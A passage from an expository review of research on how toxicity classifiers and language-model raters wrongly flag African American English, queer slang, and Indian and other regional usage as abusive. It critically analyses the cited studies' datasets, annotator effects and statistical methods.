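| Waseem and Hovy: racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The Waseem dataset includes new labels by feminist and anti-racism activists, and the Golbeck dataset consists of tweets that its creators found with ten keywords and labelled themselves. All five classifiers, including the one trained on the activists' labels, flagged Black-aligned tweets more often under most labels. The exception was the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which the classifier hardly ever used for either group.

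These ratios again compare how often tweets were flagged, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the test on tweets containing the same keyword. If the groups differ only because one uses a certain word more often, the gap should disappear among tweets that all contain it. The first pair of columns shows the results for the n-word spelled with "-a", and the second pair shows the results for "b*tch".

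| Training dataset and label | n-word: Black-aligned | n-word: white-aligned | "b*tch": Black-aligned | "b*tch": white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase: hate speech | 57.8% | 64.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Hatebase: offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Founta: hateful | 91.2% | 93.0% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Founta: abusive | 8.6% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| Waseem: sexism | 4.0% | 2.6% | 34.9% | 29.0% |
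| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 14.7% | 10.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| Golbeck: harassment | 8.5% | 7.8% | 9.9% | 9.1% |

Most gaps shrank. For tweets with the n-word, the hate speech gap reversed, and the Hatebase classifier flagged white-aligned tweets more often. This is the better direction, because the word is more likely to be hostile when white people use it. One gap grew. The Founta classifier labelled Black-aligned tweets with "b*tch" hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

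Davidson and colleagues conclude that the bias tends to persist. But if we combine the two abusive labels, the Hatebase and Founta classifiers flagged practically every tweet with either keyword, whatever its dialect or other wording. (Some of the published shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so differences of a point or less mean little.) These two datasets had the largest gaps in the first test, but the remaining differences are in which abusive label a tweet receives. Better evidence of a persistent gap comes from the classifiers that flagged only some of the tweets. For example, the Waseem classifier labeled 35% of Black-aligned and 29% of white-aligned tweets with "b*tch" as sexist.

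The paper's p-values don't help in weighing these differences. For each comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from each group, calculated the share of flagged tweets in every sample, and ran a t-test on the two lists of 1,000 shares. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Drawing more samples from the same tweets therefore raises t without adding any information about the tweets. For the n-word and harassment (8.5% against 7.8%), t was 6.0, which is highly significant, but with 10 samples from each group it would have been about 0.6, which is not significant. With more than a million tweets in each group, chance can't explain the ten-point gaps in the first test, but the small gaps are significant only because the researchers drew so many samples.

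### Do the tweets differ in profanity?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the two groups of tweets may contain different amounts of swearing or real abuse, so even a perfectly accurate classifier might flag one group more often. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The n-word appears in 2.25% of their Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "b*tch" appears in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

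The dialect detector makes the problem worse because it may rely on the same words as the abuse classifier. If the n-word is typical both of tweets from Black neighbourhoods and of tweets that annotators labelled abusive, it raises both the AAE score and the abuse score. The two scores will then correlate even if nothing else about the dialect affects the classifier.

The Hatebase classifier gave one of its two abusive labels to 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if every tweet containing the n-word or "b*tch" was flagged only because of that word, a rough estimate from the published figures is that the n-word would account for 2.1 points and "b*tch" for 1.2, together about a quarter of the gap. The same calculation for the Founta classifier gives slightly less. Other swear words could account for much of the rest.

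Comparing authors by self-reported race avoids the circularity, since it doesn't need a dialect detector. Sap and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.5 this way. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) made the same kind of comparison with a stronger language model, RoBERTa, trained on the Founta dataset. The model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. So the dialect detector did not create the gap. But African American and white authors may still swear at different rates, and nobody had labelled these tweets either.

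Even if swearing explained the whole gap, the flags could still be unjustified. The "offensive" label in the Hatebase dataset covers profanity whether or not it hurts anyone. A site that used the classifier to remove abuse would therefore delete harmless tweets, and more of them from people who use such words in everyday language. The objection weakens the claim that classifiers misjudge the dialect itself, but it does less to weaken the claim that they burden its speakers.

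### Grammar or word choice?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which features of AAE cause classifiers to flag it. They trained one BERT model on the Hatebase dataset and another on the 50,487 Founta tweets that were still online. They then ran both models on 50,000 tweets that the dialect detector rated at least 90% likely to be AAE.

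For word choice, they replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" or "man" for the n-word, in about 6,000 tweets. For grammar, they listed phrases typical of four kinds of AAE construction and looked at tweets containing them. The table shows the share of tweets that received either of the two abusive labels.

| AAE tweets | Hatebase model | Founta model |
|---|---|---|
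| All 50,000 | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| With AAE auxiliary verbs ("we was", "finna") | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| With aspect markers ("he be", "I been") | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| With preverbal markers ("ain't", "she done") | 29.3% | 27.2% |
| With swear words, original wording | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| With swear words, after replacement | 66.0% | 56.5% |

The fourth kind of construction, which includes double negatives, occurred in only 138 tweets. Tweets with typical AAE grammar were flagged at nearly the same rates as the whole collection, while replacing swear words removed between a third and two fifths of the flags in the swearing sample. If the 6,000 tweets are representative of how the models treat swearing, word choice affects flagging far more than these constructions do.

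The result for grammar is weaker than it looks. All 50,000 tweets were very likely AAE, so the test compares AAE tweets that contain a listed phrase with AAE tweets that mostly do not, rather than with white-aligned tweets. The tweets without a listed phrase may also contain other dialect features that raise the score. The lists are also crude. The one for auxiliary verbs includes "gonna" and "wanna", which many white Americans use too. A few listed phrases have the plural of the n-word or "b*tch" as their subject, so they mix grammar with word choice.

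The result for swearing has the opposite weakness, because the replacements were imperfect. When the researchers checked 50 rewritten tweets, 78% were free of swear words and had kept their meaning. More than half of the rewritten tweets were still flagged, perhaps because of leftover insults, dialect spelling or real hostility, but the test can't separate these causes. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated this part in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed that replacing swear words reduces flags, but found that the size of the reduction depends heavily on the choice of replacement words.

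Word choice and grammar are not always separate. According to Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him", with some added emphasis. A list of swear words includes "ass", but here the word is part of a dialect construction and does not insult anyone.

### Sentences with the same meaning

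Both versions in a pair like this one mean the same thing, so different amounts of abuse can't explain the gap in scores. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without a swear word. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. The open classifier Detoxify scored them at 0.03 and 0.76. Unusual spelling alone can raise the score a great deal, but the researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

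Zhou and colleagues produced pairs on a larger scale by having GPT-3, an early large language model, translate AAE tweets from the Founta dataset into white-aligned English. A classifier judged the translation harmless for 954 (12%) of the 8,260 AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic. The researchers read 50 of these 954 tweets and, on average, judged that 84% should not have been labelled toxic. This suggests that roughly one in ten toxic labels on AAE tweets depended on the wording and was wrong.

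That estimate could be too low, since many translations kept the original swear words and the classifier was trained on biased labels. It could also be too high, since GPT-3 sometimes softened a tweet. For example, it changed "That n*gga needs anger management" to "That guy needs anger management", which again changes a word and not the grammar. Pairs that differ only in grammar and in spellings that reflect pronunciation would give a better estimate. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses 35 such pairs, but it tests prompted language models rather than trained classifiers.

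To separate the effect of dialect from that of swearing, Resende and colleagues also counted how many expressions from a dictionary of African American speech occurred in each of 500 tweets, half of them AAE. They then estimated how this count affects the score when other features, including swear words, stay the same. Going from the fewest to the most dictionary expressions affected Perspective's score about a quarter as much as going from the fewest to the most swear words, and Detoxify's about a fifth as much. Leaving out all texts with swear words did not significantly change their results.

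Dialect vocabulary seems to have its own effect, but a much smaller one than profanity. However, the dictionary is a poor measure of dialect. White interviewees from Ohio used more of its expressions per interview (480) than African American interviewees did (434), presumably because it lists many ordinary words that have a special meaning in AAE. This kind of measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

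### Has the gap narrowed?

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), the most recent test of a trained classifier, examined toxic-bert, a widely used open model trained on a dataset of comments from Jigsaw. On 10,000 tweets in each dialect, the average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English, a ratio of 1.9. Half of the AAE tweets scored about 0.05 or less, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for most of the difference. The average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for AAE, but both averages were below 0.05, far under any ordinary threshold.

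Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold between the two extremes. He assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so his figures are really flag rates, and the objection about profanity applies to them too.

The ratio of flag rates seems to have changed little between 2019 and 2025. By dialect, it was 2.1 to 2.2 in the tests by Sap and colleagues and 1.9 in Ghimire's. By self-reported race, it rose from 1.5 in 2019 to 1.74 in 2021, even though the later model was more advanced. That increase may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues used a sample of 12,000 tweets, and if about 9% were by African Americans, the flag rate for their tweets has a margin of error of two percentage points, so the ratio could be between about 1.5 and 2.0.

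However, these tests could hardly have detected an improvement, because the classifiers all learned from datasets that are now eight or more years old and the dialect comparisons all use tweets from 2013. The tests show that a better model doesn't remove the gap when the training data stay the same. Correcting the labels or the training has had some effect. After Zhou and colleagues relabeled the 954 tweets as harmless and retrained their model, its false positive rate on AAE tweets fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the ratio by self-reported race fell from 1.74 to 1.53. Resende and colleagues had mixed results with "Detoxify Unbiased", a model trained to reduce bias. Having more dialect expressions had no significant effect on a tweet's score, but it raised the scores of YouTube film reviews and transcribed interviews.

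It is unknown whether the classifiers that platforms use today treat AAE more fairly. Finding out would require recent posts by AAE speakers, with reliable labels for abuse. Harris and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that no such dataset existed, and the tests since then have still used the tweets from 2013.

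## How much of the bias comes from the people who label the data?

Raters who know that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) call it offensive less often than raters who see only the words. Some of the bias in classifiers therefore comes from mistaken labels as well as from the choice of texts. How much comes from labels is uncertain, partly because people disagree about which labels are mistaken.

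### Uneven samples and wrong labels

Most of the labels on the Wikipedia comments were probably right, but too few comments used "gay" harmlessly, so adding more that do corrects the problem. When a rater takes "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult, however, the label itself is wrong, and having the same raters label more tweets repeats the mistake.

Mislabeled tweets and skewed sampling can have the same effect on a classifier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen AAE tweets are abusive, and raters label those 50 and another 150 harmless ones as abusive, so 20% carry the label. Collecting tweets by searching for slurs could produce the same 20% with every label correct. In both cases the classifier learns to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse, and the correlation between AAE and the label doesn't show whether the raters or the sampling caused it.

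The Twitter datasets probably have bias from both collection and labelling, which Davidson and colleagues treat as separate sources. They point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela. The dataset's creators did not consider whether this affected the labels, or whether the workers knew English well enough for the task.

### Telling raters about the speaker

To test the labelling directly, Sap and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets from the Hatebase and Founta datasets. The tweets had a mix of dialects and original labels. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the dialect that the detector had assigned to it, and a third group saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five ratings from each group.

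The workers answered two questions: whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The mean counts "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. These are the results for AAE tweets:

| Question | Workers were told | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Nothing | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
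| | Likely race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | Nothing | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| | Likely race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

On the first question, both kinds of information lowered the mean by a fifth and cut the number of "yes" answers by 22% to 29%. On the second question, only the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 was statistically significant.

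However, both informed groups received guidance on how to label as well as information. They were told that the n-word spelled with "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The race version also included worked examples, one of which marked "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game" as not toxic. Some workers may simply have followed these instructions.

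About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. This concern applies most to the race version, the only one that clearly changed what workers said about their own reactions. Each version also had different workers (110, 143 and 81 people), so the groups may have differed from the start. The published results cover only AAE tweets, so they don't show whether the longer instructions made workers more lenient towards all tweets.

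Zhou and colleagues' translation test gave a lower figure: roughly one in ten toxic labels on AAE tweets was wrong and depended on the wording. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts individual answers and the other counts final labels. Together they suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of the offensive labels on AAE tweets in these datasets came from misjudging the speaker. Correcting that substantial share would still leave most of the labels in place, along with the effect of searching for tweets by slur.

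### What raters believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined which raters find AAE offensive. In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five were in AAE, five contained swearing and five were prejudiced against Black people, with no overlap. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

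Ratings of the anti-Black posts varied strongly with the raters' beliefs. People who scored higher on the racism scale rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). People who think hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53).

The effects were tiny for the AAE posts. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.09 with ratings of racism, and no attitude was significantly related to ratings of offensiveness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. Sabadin and colleagues report both findings side by side without their sizes, which makes the two effects seem equally strong.

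White and Black raters' average offensiveness ratings for the AAE posts differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Only 13% of the participants were Black, and they may not all speak AAE, so the result does not show that AAE speakers and non-speakers agree.

A second study had fewer raters (173) but more posts (571), 270 of them in AAE. In this study, conservatives did rate AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and the difference was largest for posts with the n-word spelled with "-a". But the AAE posts could contain swearing or slurs, and conservatives in the first study had rated plain swearing as more offensive too. The difference may therefore have more to do with vulgar words than with the dialect.

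Raters' prejudice explains missed racism much better than it explains wrongful flags on AAE. Ignorance of the dialect could affect liberal and conservative raters alike, which would fit the weak correlations, but the study did not measure how well its raters knew AAE.

### Raters from the groups concerned

If outsiders misread a text, members of the group might label it better. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three sets of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group of people who were neither. All three labelled the same 25,500 comments from the forum collection that Borkan and colleagues had used. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

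Overall, the groups differed little in how often they called comments toxic, and control raters were, if anything, slightly more lenient. The odds that a control rater called a comment toxic were 0.96 times those for an LGBTQ rater and 0.99 times those for an African American rater, and the second difference was not significant.

Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. On about 12% of comments, a group's mean rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, about equally often in each direction. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the means were identical. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, found a comment that called homosexuality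 a deviation from normal behaviour toxic. A classifier trained only on outsiders' labels would learn to flag the first comment and pass the second.

Recruitment may have made the groups more alike. Applicants had to answer at least 75% of a set of screening questions "correctly", and the contractor chose those with the highest scores. People whose idea of toxicity differed much from Jigsaw's would have failed.

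Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group's labels. The one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was less likely than the control version to score harmless template sentences containing "queer", "homosexual" or "Muslim" above toxic sentences about other groups. The one trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer".

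*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected toxicity ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post was rated by three members of the group it was about and three outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ones to posts about Asian people.

Chance alone would cause many such disagreements. Suppose 60% of members and 60% of outsiders find a post toxic, and each group's label is the majority view of a panel of three. Each panel then has a 65% chance of calling the post toxic, and the two panels disagree 46% of the time, even though members and outsiders hold the same views. The 27.5% therefore overstates the difference between members and outsiders. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a difference, since chance would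 not make outsiders consistently harsher about some groups and milder about others.

Both studies chose texts that mention a group, so they show that wrong labels can add to the bias against identity terms, but they don't test dialect directly or show whether AAE speakers would label AAE tweets differently.

### Whose reading counts?

Expert labelling has not solved the problem either. The classifier trained on the activists' labels in the Waseem dataset still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. The activists labelled tweets from Waseem and Hovy's original keyword search, so the sampling could have produced the gap even if every label was right. Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may have biases similar to those of other raters, but the result doesn't establish this. It does show that expert labels are not enough to correct a skewed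 collection of tweets.

Researchers disagree about whether the n-word spelled with "-a" should count as offensive. When Davidson and others built the Hatebase dataset, they told workers to judge the whole tweet rather than any single word, but many workers still labelled tweets with this word offensive. Critics replied that labelling the word offensive is always wrong, because AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues agree that nobody should penalise African Americans for using it, but object that this doesn't settle what to do when a white user says it to a Black user. A label based only on the words would be wrong for one of these speakers.

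Suvarna and colleagues would settle such disputes by treating the targeted group's judgement as correct. A later study, involving two of the same researchers, casts doubt on this approach because members of the targeted groups agreed little with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQ people and women to label 100 posts containing a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.21 for "b*tch", 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word.

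Telling raters to assume that the author belonged to the group hardly improved their agreement on whether to report a post, which was 0.18, compared with 0.15 for an outside author. The exact values are unreliable because the sample was only 21 people, recruited through networks of AI researchers. But low agreement is normal in this field. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a set of chatbot conversations with 123 ratings each.

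The question raters are asked can affect their labels as much as their identity does. In the experiment on dialect and race, workers who were told nothing about the speaker rated an AAE tweet as offensive to themselves in 26.9% of answers, but said it could offend anyone in 42.5%. That difference is larger than the effect of any information workers were given about the speaker.

Speakers of the dialect are the right people to settle some of these disagreements, such as when a rater mistakes "his ass" for an insult. Whether a friendly message with a swear word belongs on a site depends on the site's rules, and knowing the dialect doesn't settle that.

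*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) compares raters without deciding who is right. It uses 135,556 labels by 8,472 people to compare how two groups of raters labelled the same posts. Suppose the groups agree on 80 of 100 posts, the first is harsher on 15 and the second is harsher on 5. The prevalence of the difference is 20/100, or 0.2, and its intensity is (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5. An intensity of 0 means that the disagreements balance out, as they nearly did in Goyal's data. Reporting prevalence as well shows how often the groups disagree, even when their averages match.

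### Language models as raters

Language models now do some of this labelling, and they can be asked to predict how a given group would judge a text. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that they are often better at this than people. The aim is to estimate *p*, the share of the group that would find a comment toxic. If researchers ask *k* randomly chosen members for their own yes-or-no opinion and average the answers, the expected squared error is:

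*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*

With *p* = 0.6, the error is 0.24 for one person and 0.06 for a panel of four. A model's estimate hardly varies between runs, so its error comes mainly from being consistently too high or too low. The model is more accurate than the panel whenever its error is smaller than the panel's. On 120 comments, measured against the views of at least 50 women per comment, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

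The advantage shrinks in the cases where it would be most useful here. In a second dataset, the model's error grew as the group became more specific, and it was larger for Black raters than for white raters. Human raters also beat most of the models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ. Amin and colleagues add that, however accurate the model, some decisions may be legitimate only if the people affected take part.

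Asking a model to imitate a particular person works less well. Giorgi and colleagues (2024) found that the models they tested had their own biases, which differed significantly from those of the people they were imitating. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found that models used only some of the demographic details they received and tended towards an aggregate view.

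Models also react to dialect without any such instructions. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 models in early 2026 on 20 short, angry or frustrated messages, each written in both AAE and standard English. Eighteen called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. The way the messages were sampled can't explain this gap, because both versions of each message had the same content. A classifier trained on these models' labels would learn the bias.

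The usual check, comparing a model's labels with people's on a small sample, would probably miss this bias. If 10 of 200 sampled texts are in AAE, a 9-point gap changes about one label. The human labels may also have the same bias, and then the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

### Why biased labels hide the bias

Wrong labels also distort the false positive rate (FPR), because a wrongful flag counts as correct if the raters made the same mistake. In this invented example, raters recognise all real abuse but mislabel some harmless tweets:

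| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled abusive by mistake | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged among these | 280 | 45 |
| Labelled harmless | 700 | 950 |
| Flagged among these | 70 | 55 |
| FPR according to the labels | 10% | 5.8% |
| True FPR | 35% | 10% |

The labels show a gap of about 4 percentage points, while the true gap is 25. If *m* is the share of harmless texts that raters mislabel, the relation is:

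True FPR = *m* × (share of mislabelled texts flagged) + (1 − *m*) × measured FPR

The measured false-positive rate is too low whenever the classifier flags harmless texts that raters mislabelled as offensive more often than harmless texts they labelled correctly. This is likely when the classifier was trained on the same raters' labels. In the Hatebase dataset, the 46% rate for AAE tweets covers only the roughly 8% that raters had not called offensive. If a fifth of the "offensive" labels were wrong, and the classifier flagged those tweets as often as the others labelled offensive, the true rate would be about 80%.

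Raters who overlook real abuse cause the opposite error, because the classifier's correct flags then count as false positives. If they overlook racism mainly in white-aligned tweets, the measured FPR for those tweets is too high, which again makes the gap between the dialects look smaller.

Biased labels can also make an improved classifier look worse. If a new model correctly left all 300 mislabelled AAE tweets unflagged, the test would count them as 300 missed cases of abuse. This may have affected Goyal and colleagues' results. Their classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control version on template sentences (an AUC of 0.987 against 0.973) and on HateCheck (0.792 against 0.746), but worse on forum comments labelled by general raters (0.869 against 0.903). The last result could mean that it makes more mistakes, or that its output differs from those raters' labels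 where the labels are wrong.

Template sentences, swap tests and matched sentences in two dialects largely avoid the problem. For real posts, researchers can keep every rater's answer instead of only the majority label, and calculate the FPR separately from each group's answers. Goyal and colleagues published all 382,500 individual ratings, so this is possible for comments about African Americans and LGBTQ people. Comparable ratings of AAE posts by people who speak the dialect would show how much the measured gap depends on outsiders' labels.

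## Which other community slang and regional usage is mistaken for abuse?

Classifiers also give high abuse scores to drag slang, to slurs that LGBTQ people use about themselves, and to some words that are ordinary in India or Nigeria. There is much less evidence for this than for African American English (AAE), and hardly any for most regional dialects.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

The best-known example is *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the tweets of prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated many of the drag queens' accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. They explain this as "mock impoliteness", a practice in which LGBTQ people trade friendly insults, partly to get used to hostility from outsiders. They also read some of the tweets and found that usually offensive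 words had other meanings there.

The comparison is striking, but an account's average score is a poor measure of misclassification. Suppose a drag queen posts 1,000 tweets, of which 300 contain friendly swearing and score 0.8, while the rest score 0.1. Her average is 0.31. A white nationalist posts 100 open insults that score 0.8 and 900 courteous tweets, scoring 0.2, about which of his neighbours should leave the country. His average is 0.26. (All these figures are invented.)

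The classifier produces this ranking because it mistakes friendly swearing for hostility and gives low scores to hostility expressed politely. Missing polite hostility is a serious failure in a hate speech detector, but Perspective's toxicity score mainly measures rudeness, and the white nationalist in the example is rarely rude. Twitter's rules may have widened the difference in scores, because white nationalists who posted slurs risked suspension, which gave those who still had accounts a reason to be polite.

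An average score also doesn't show how many tweets a site would remove. An account averages 0.3 if every tweet scores 0.3, but also if a quarter of its tweets score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. If a site removes tweets that score above 0.8, the first account loses none and the second loses a quarter. A false positive rate would measure how often harmless tweets are flagged, but calculating it requires someone to label individual tweets. The close reading by Dias Oliva and colleagues is therefore better evidence of misclassification than the ranking that made the study famous.

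The same problem affects *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023), which compared Twitter users by the pronouns in their profiles. Users with non-binary pronouns posted more tweets with toxicity scores above 0.9 than other users, although such tweets made up less than 1% of each group's tweets. The researchers noticed that harmless tweets with swear words often scored high, so more frequent swearing could explain the difference, as with AAE.

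### Slang without slurs

All the examples in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, are harmless, so every flag is a mistake. At a threshold of 0.5, HateBERT, a hate speech model, flagged 31% of them. A simpler classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments flagged 8%. That classifier is part of the filter for Dolma, a large collection of training text for language models, so its mistakes can remove queer slang from the training data.

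Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some expressions without slurs scored just as high. Many of these were drag slang, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly), which comes from African American and Latino communities. The researchers suspect that the models also mistake the c-word, which can be a compliment in queer slang, for the usual insult to women. The results show that the classifiers misjudge queer slang, but they include no comparable figure for other informal English, so they don't show that the classifiers misjudge queer slang more.

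### Words from other countries

Most of this research concerns American speech. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, looked elsewhere. They ran Perspective on 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, all posted in 2018 and 2019. Their examples from India show errors in both directions:

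| Sentence or phrase | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering "muslims" | 0.67 | The same prayer for suffering "people" | 0.36 |
| A complaint about "presstitutes" | 0.18 | The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A common Hindi insult, then "let it go!" | 0.10 | The English equivalent, then "let it go!" | 0.97 |

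A Tamilian is a Tamil person, so the first score is as mistaken as the one for "I am a gay man". "Presstitute" is an Indian insult for journalists that Perspective evidently failed to detect.

To find such words without a ready-made list, the team first looked for words that were unusually common in a country's high-scoring tweets and also unusually common in that country compared with the others. They found between 260 and 666 words per country. A word could qualify because it raises the score or only because it often appears near real insults. To distinguish the two cases, the team replaced "person" with each noun or name in 33 template sentences, which ranged from friendly ("I am going to the movies with a person") to hostile ("I hate person").

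The words fell into four groups according to how they changed Perspective's scores. Strong insults pushed every sentence close to the maximum. Words such as "muslim", "indian" and "feminist" also raised scores, but mostly for sentences in the middle of the range. A third group, which included several local slurs, had a weaker effect. The last group, which contained harmless words but also some local slurs, hardly changed the scores.

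Ghosh and colleagues then asked 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group that included "muslim" and "indian" no more offensive than words that left the scores unchanged, which supports the view that Perspective was wrong about them. Nigerian raters found the corresponding group, which included "feminist" and "africans" but also "maggot", more offensive than words that had no effect. Some scores that look mistaken to outsiders may therefore match local opinion. However, the raters judged the words out of context, and people may rate a word as "sometimes offensive" because they have seen it in insults. Ghosh and colleagues add that their Indian raters probably overrepresent the middle class and upper castes.

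These words for religions, nationalities and political groups are closer to identity terms than to dialect. The lists of words from high-scoring tweets also include ordinary dialect words, such as "pickney" (child) and "unnu" (plural "you") on Jamaica's list and "chop" ("eat" in Nigerian Pidgin) on Nigeria's. But a word can be on a list without having raised the score, and the template test left out verbs and pronouns. The study is therefore good evidence that Perspective misjudged group names from outside the United States, but only weak evidence that it misjudged regional English.

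Classifiers may pick up these associations before they are trained on labelled data. Ghosh and colleagues built a classifier by training DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on Jigsaw's forum comments. When they deleted every training comment that contained one of 120 suspect words, the classifier got no better at separating harmless comments with those words from toxic comments without them (the BPSN AUC went from 0.88 to 0.86). They suspect that DistilBERT had already learned to associate the words with hostility during its initial training on unlabelled text.

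### Mixed languages and scripts

Many people write two languages in one message, or write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. According to Sabadin and colleagues, test sets seldom include mixed-language text, so the error rates for it are largely unknown. But they measured how five systems handled Hindi in Latin letters, using *Multilingual HateCheck*. Its harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, like those in the English HateCheck, so the error rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary posts.

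A list of offensive words flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, but it also missed all the implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or swearing). Its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so it could not match anything written in Latin letters. Judged by false positives alone, Hindi would have ranked as the most fairly treated of the eleven languages. A multilingual classifier flagged 58% of the harmless sentences in Hindi and 52% in English, and missed 19% of the implicit hate in Hindi and 42% in English. The three guard models missed more implicit hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language.

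The native speakers who checked the French test labelled 55% of its supposedly harmless sentences hateful, so a classifier that flags these sentences may be agreeing with ordinary French readers.

The test has one set of sentences per language, so it can't show whether a classifier treats Moroccan Arabic differently from Egyptian Arabic, or Swiss German differently from the German spoken in Berlin. That would require posts in each dialect, labelled by people who speak it.

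### Reclaimed slurs when the author is known

A dictionary of Indian English could correct the score for "Tamilian", but no dictionary can correct the score for a reclaimed slur, because its meaning depends on the writer. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how much language models improve when the prompt states whether the writer belongs to the targeted group.

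The researchers started with three million tweets by about 3,000 users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked tweets that used a slur in a seemingly harmless way but that Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [SLUR] friendships are soooo important", then filled each blank with eight slurs for LGBTQ people in turn. The test is hard because a classifier had already misjudged the tweets it was built from, so its error rates don't show how often classifiers misjudge gender-queer users in general.

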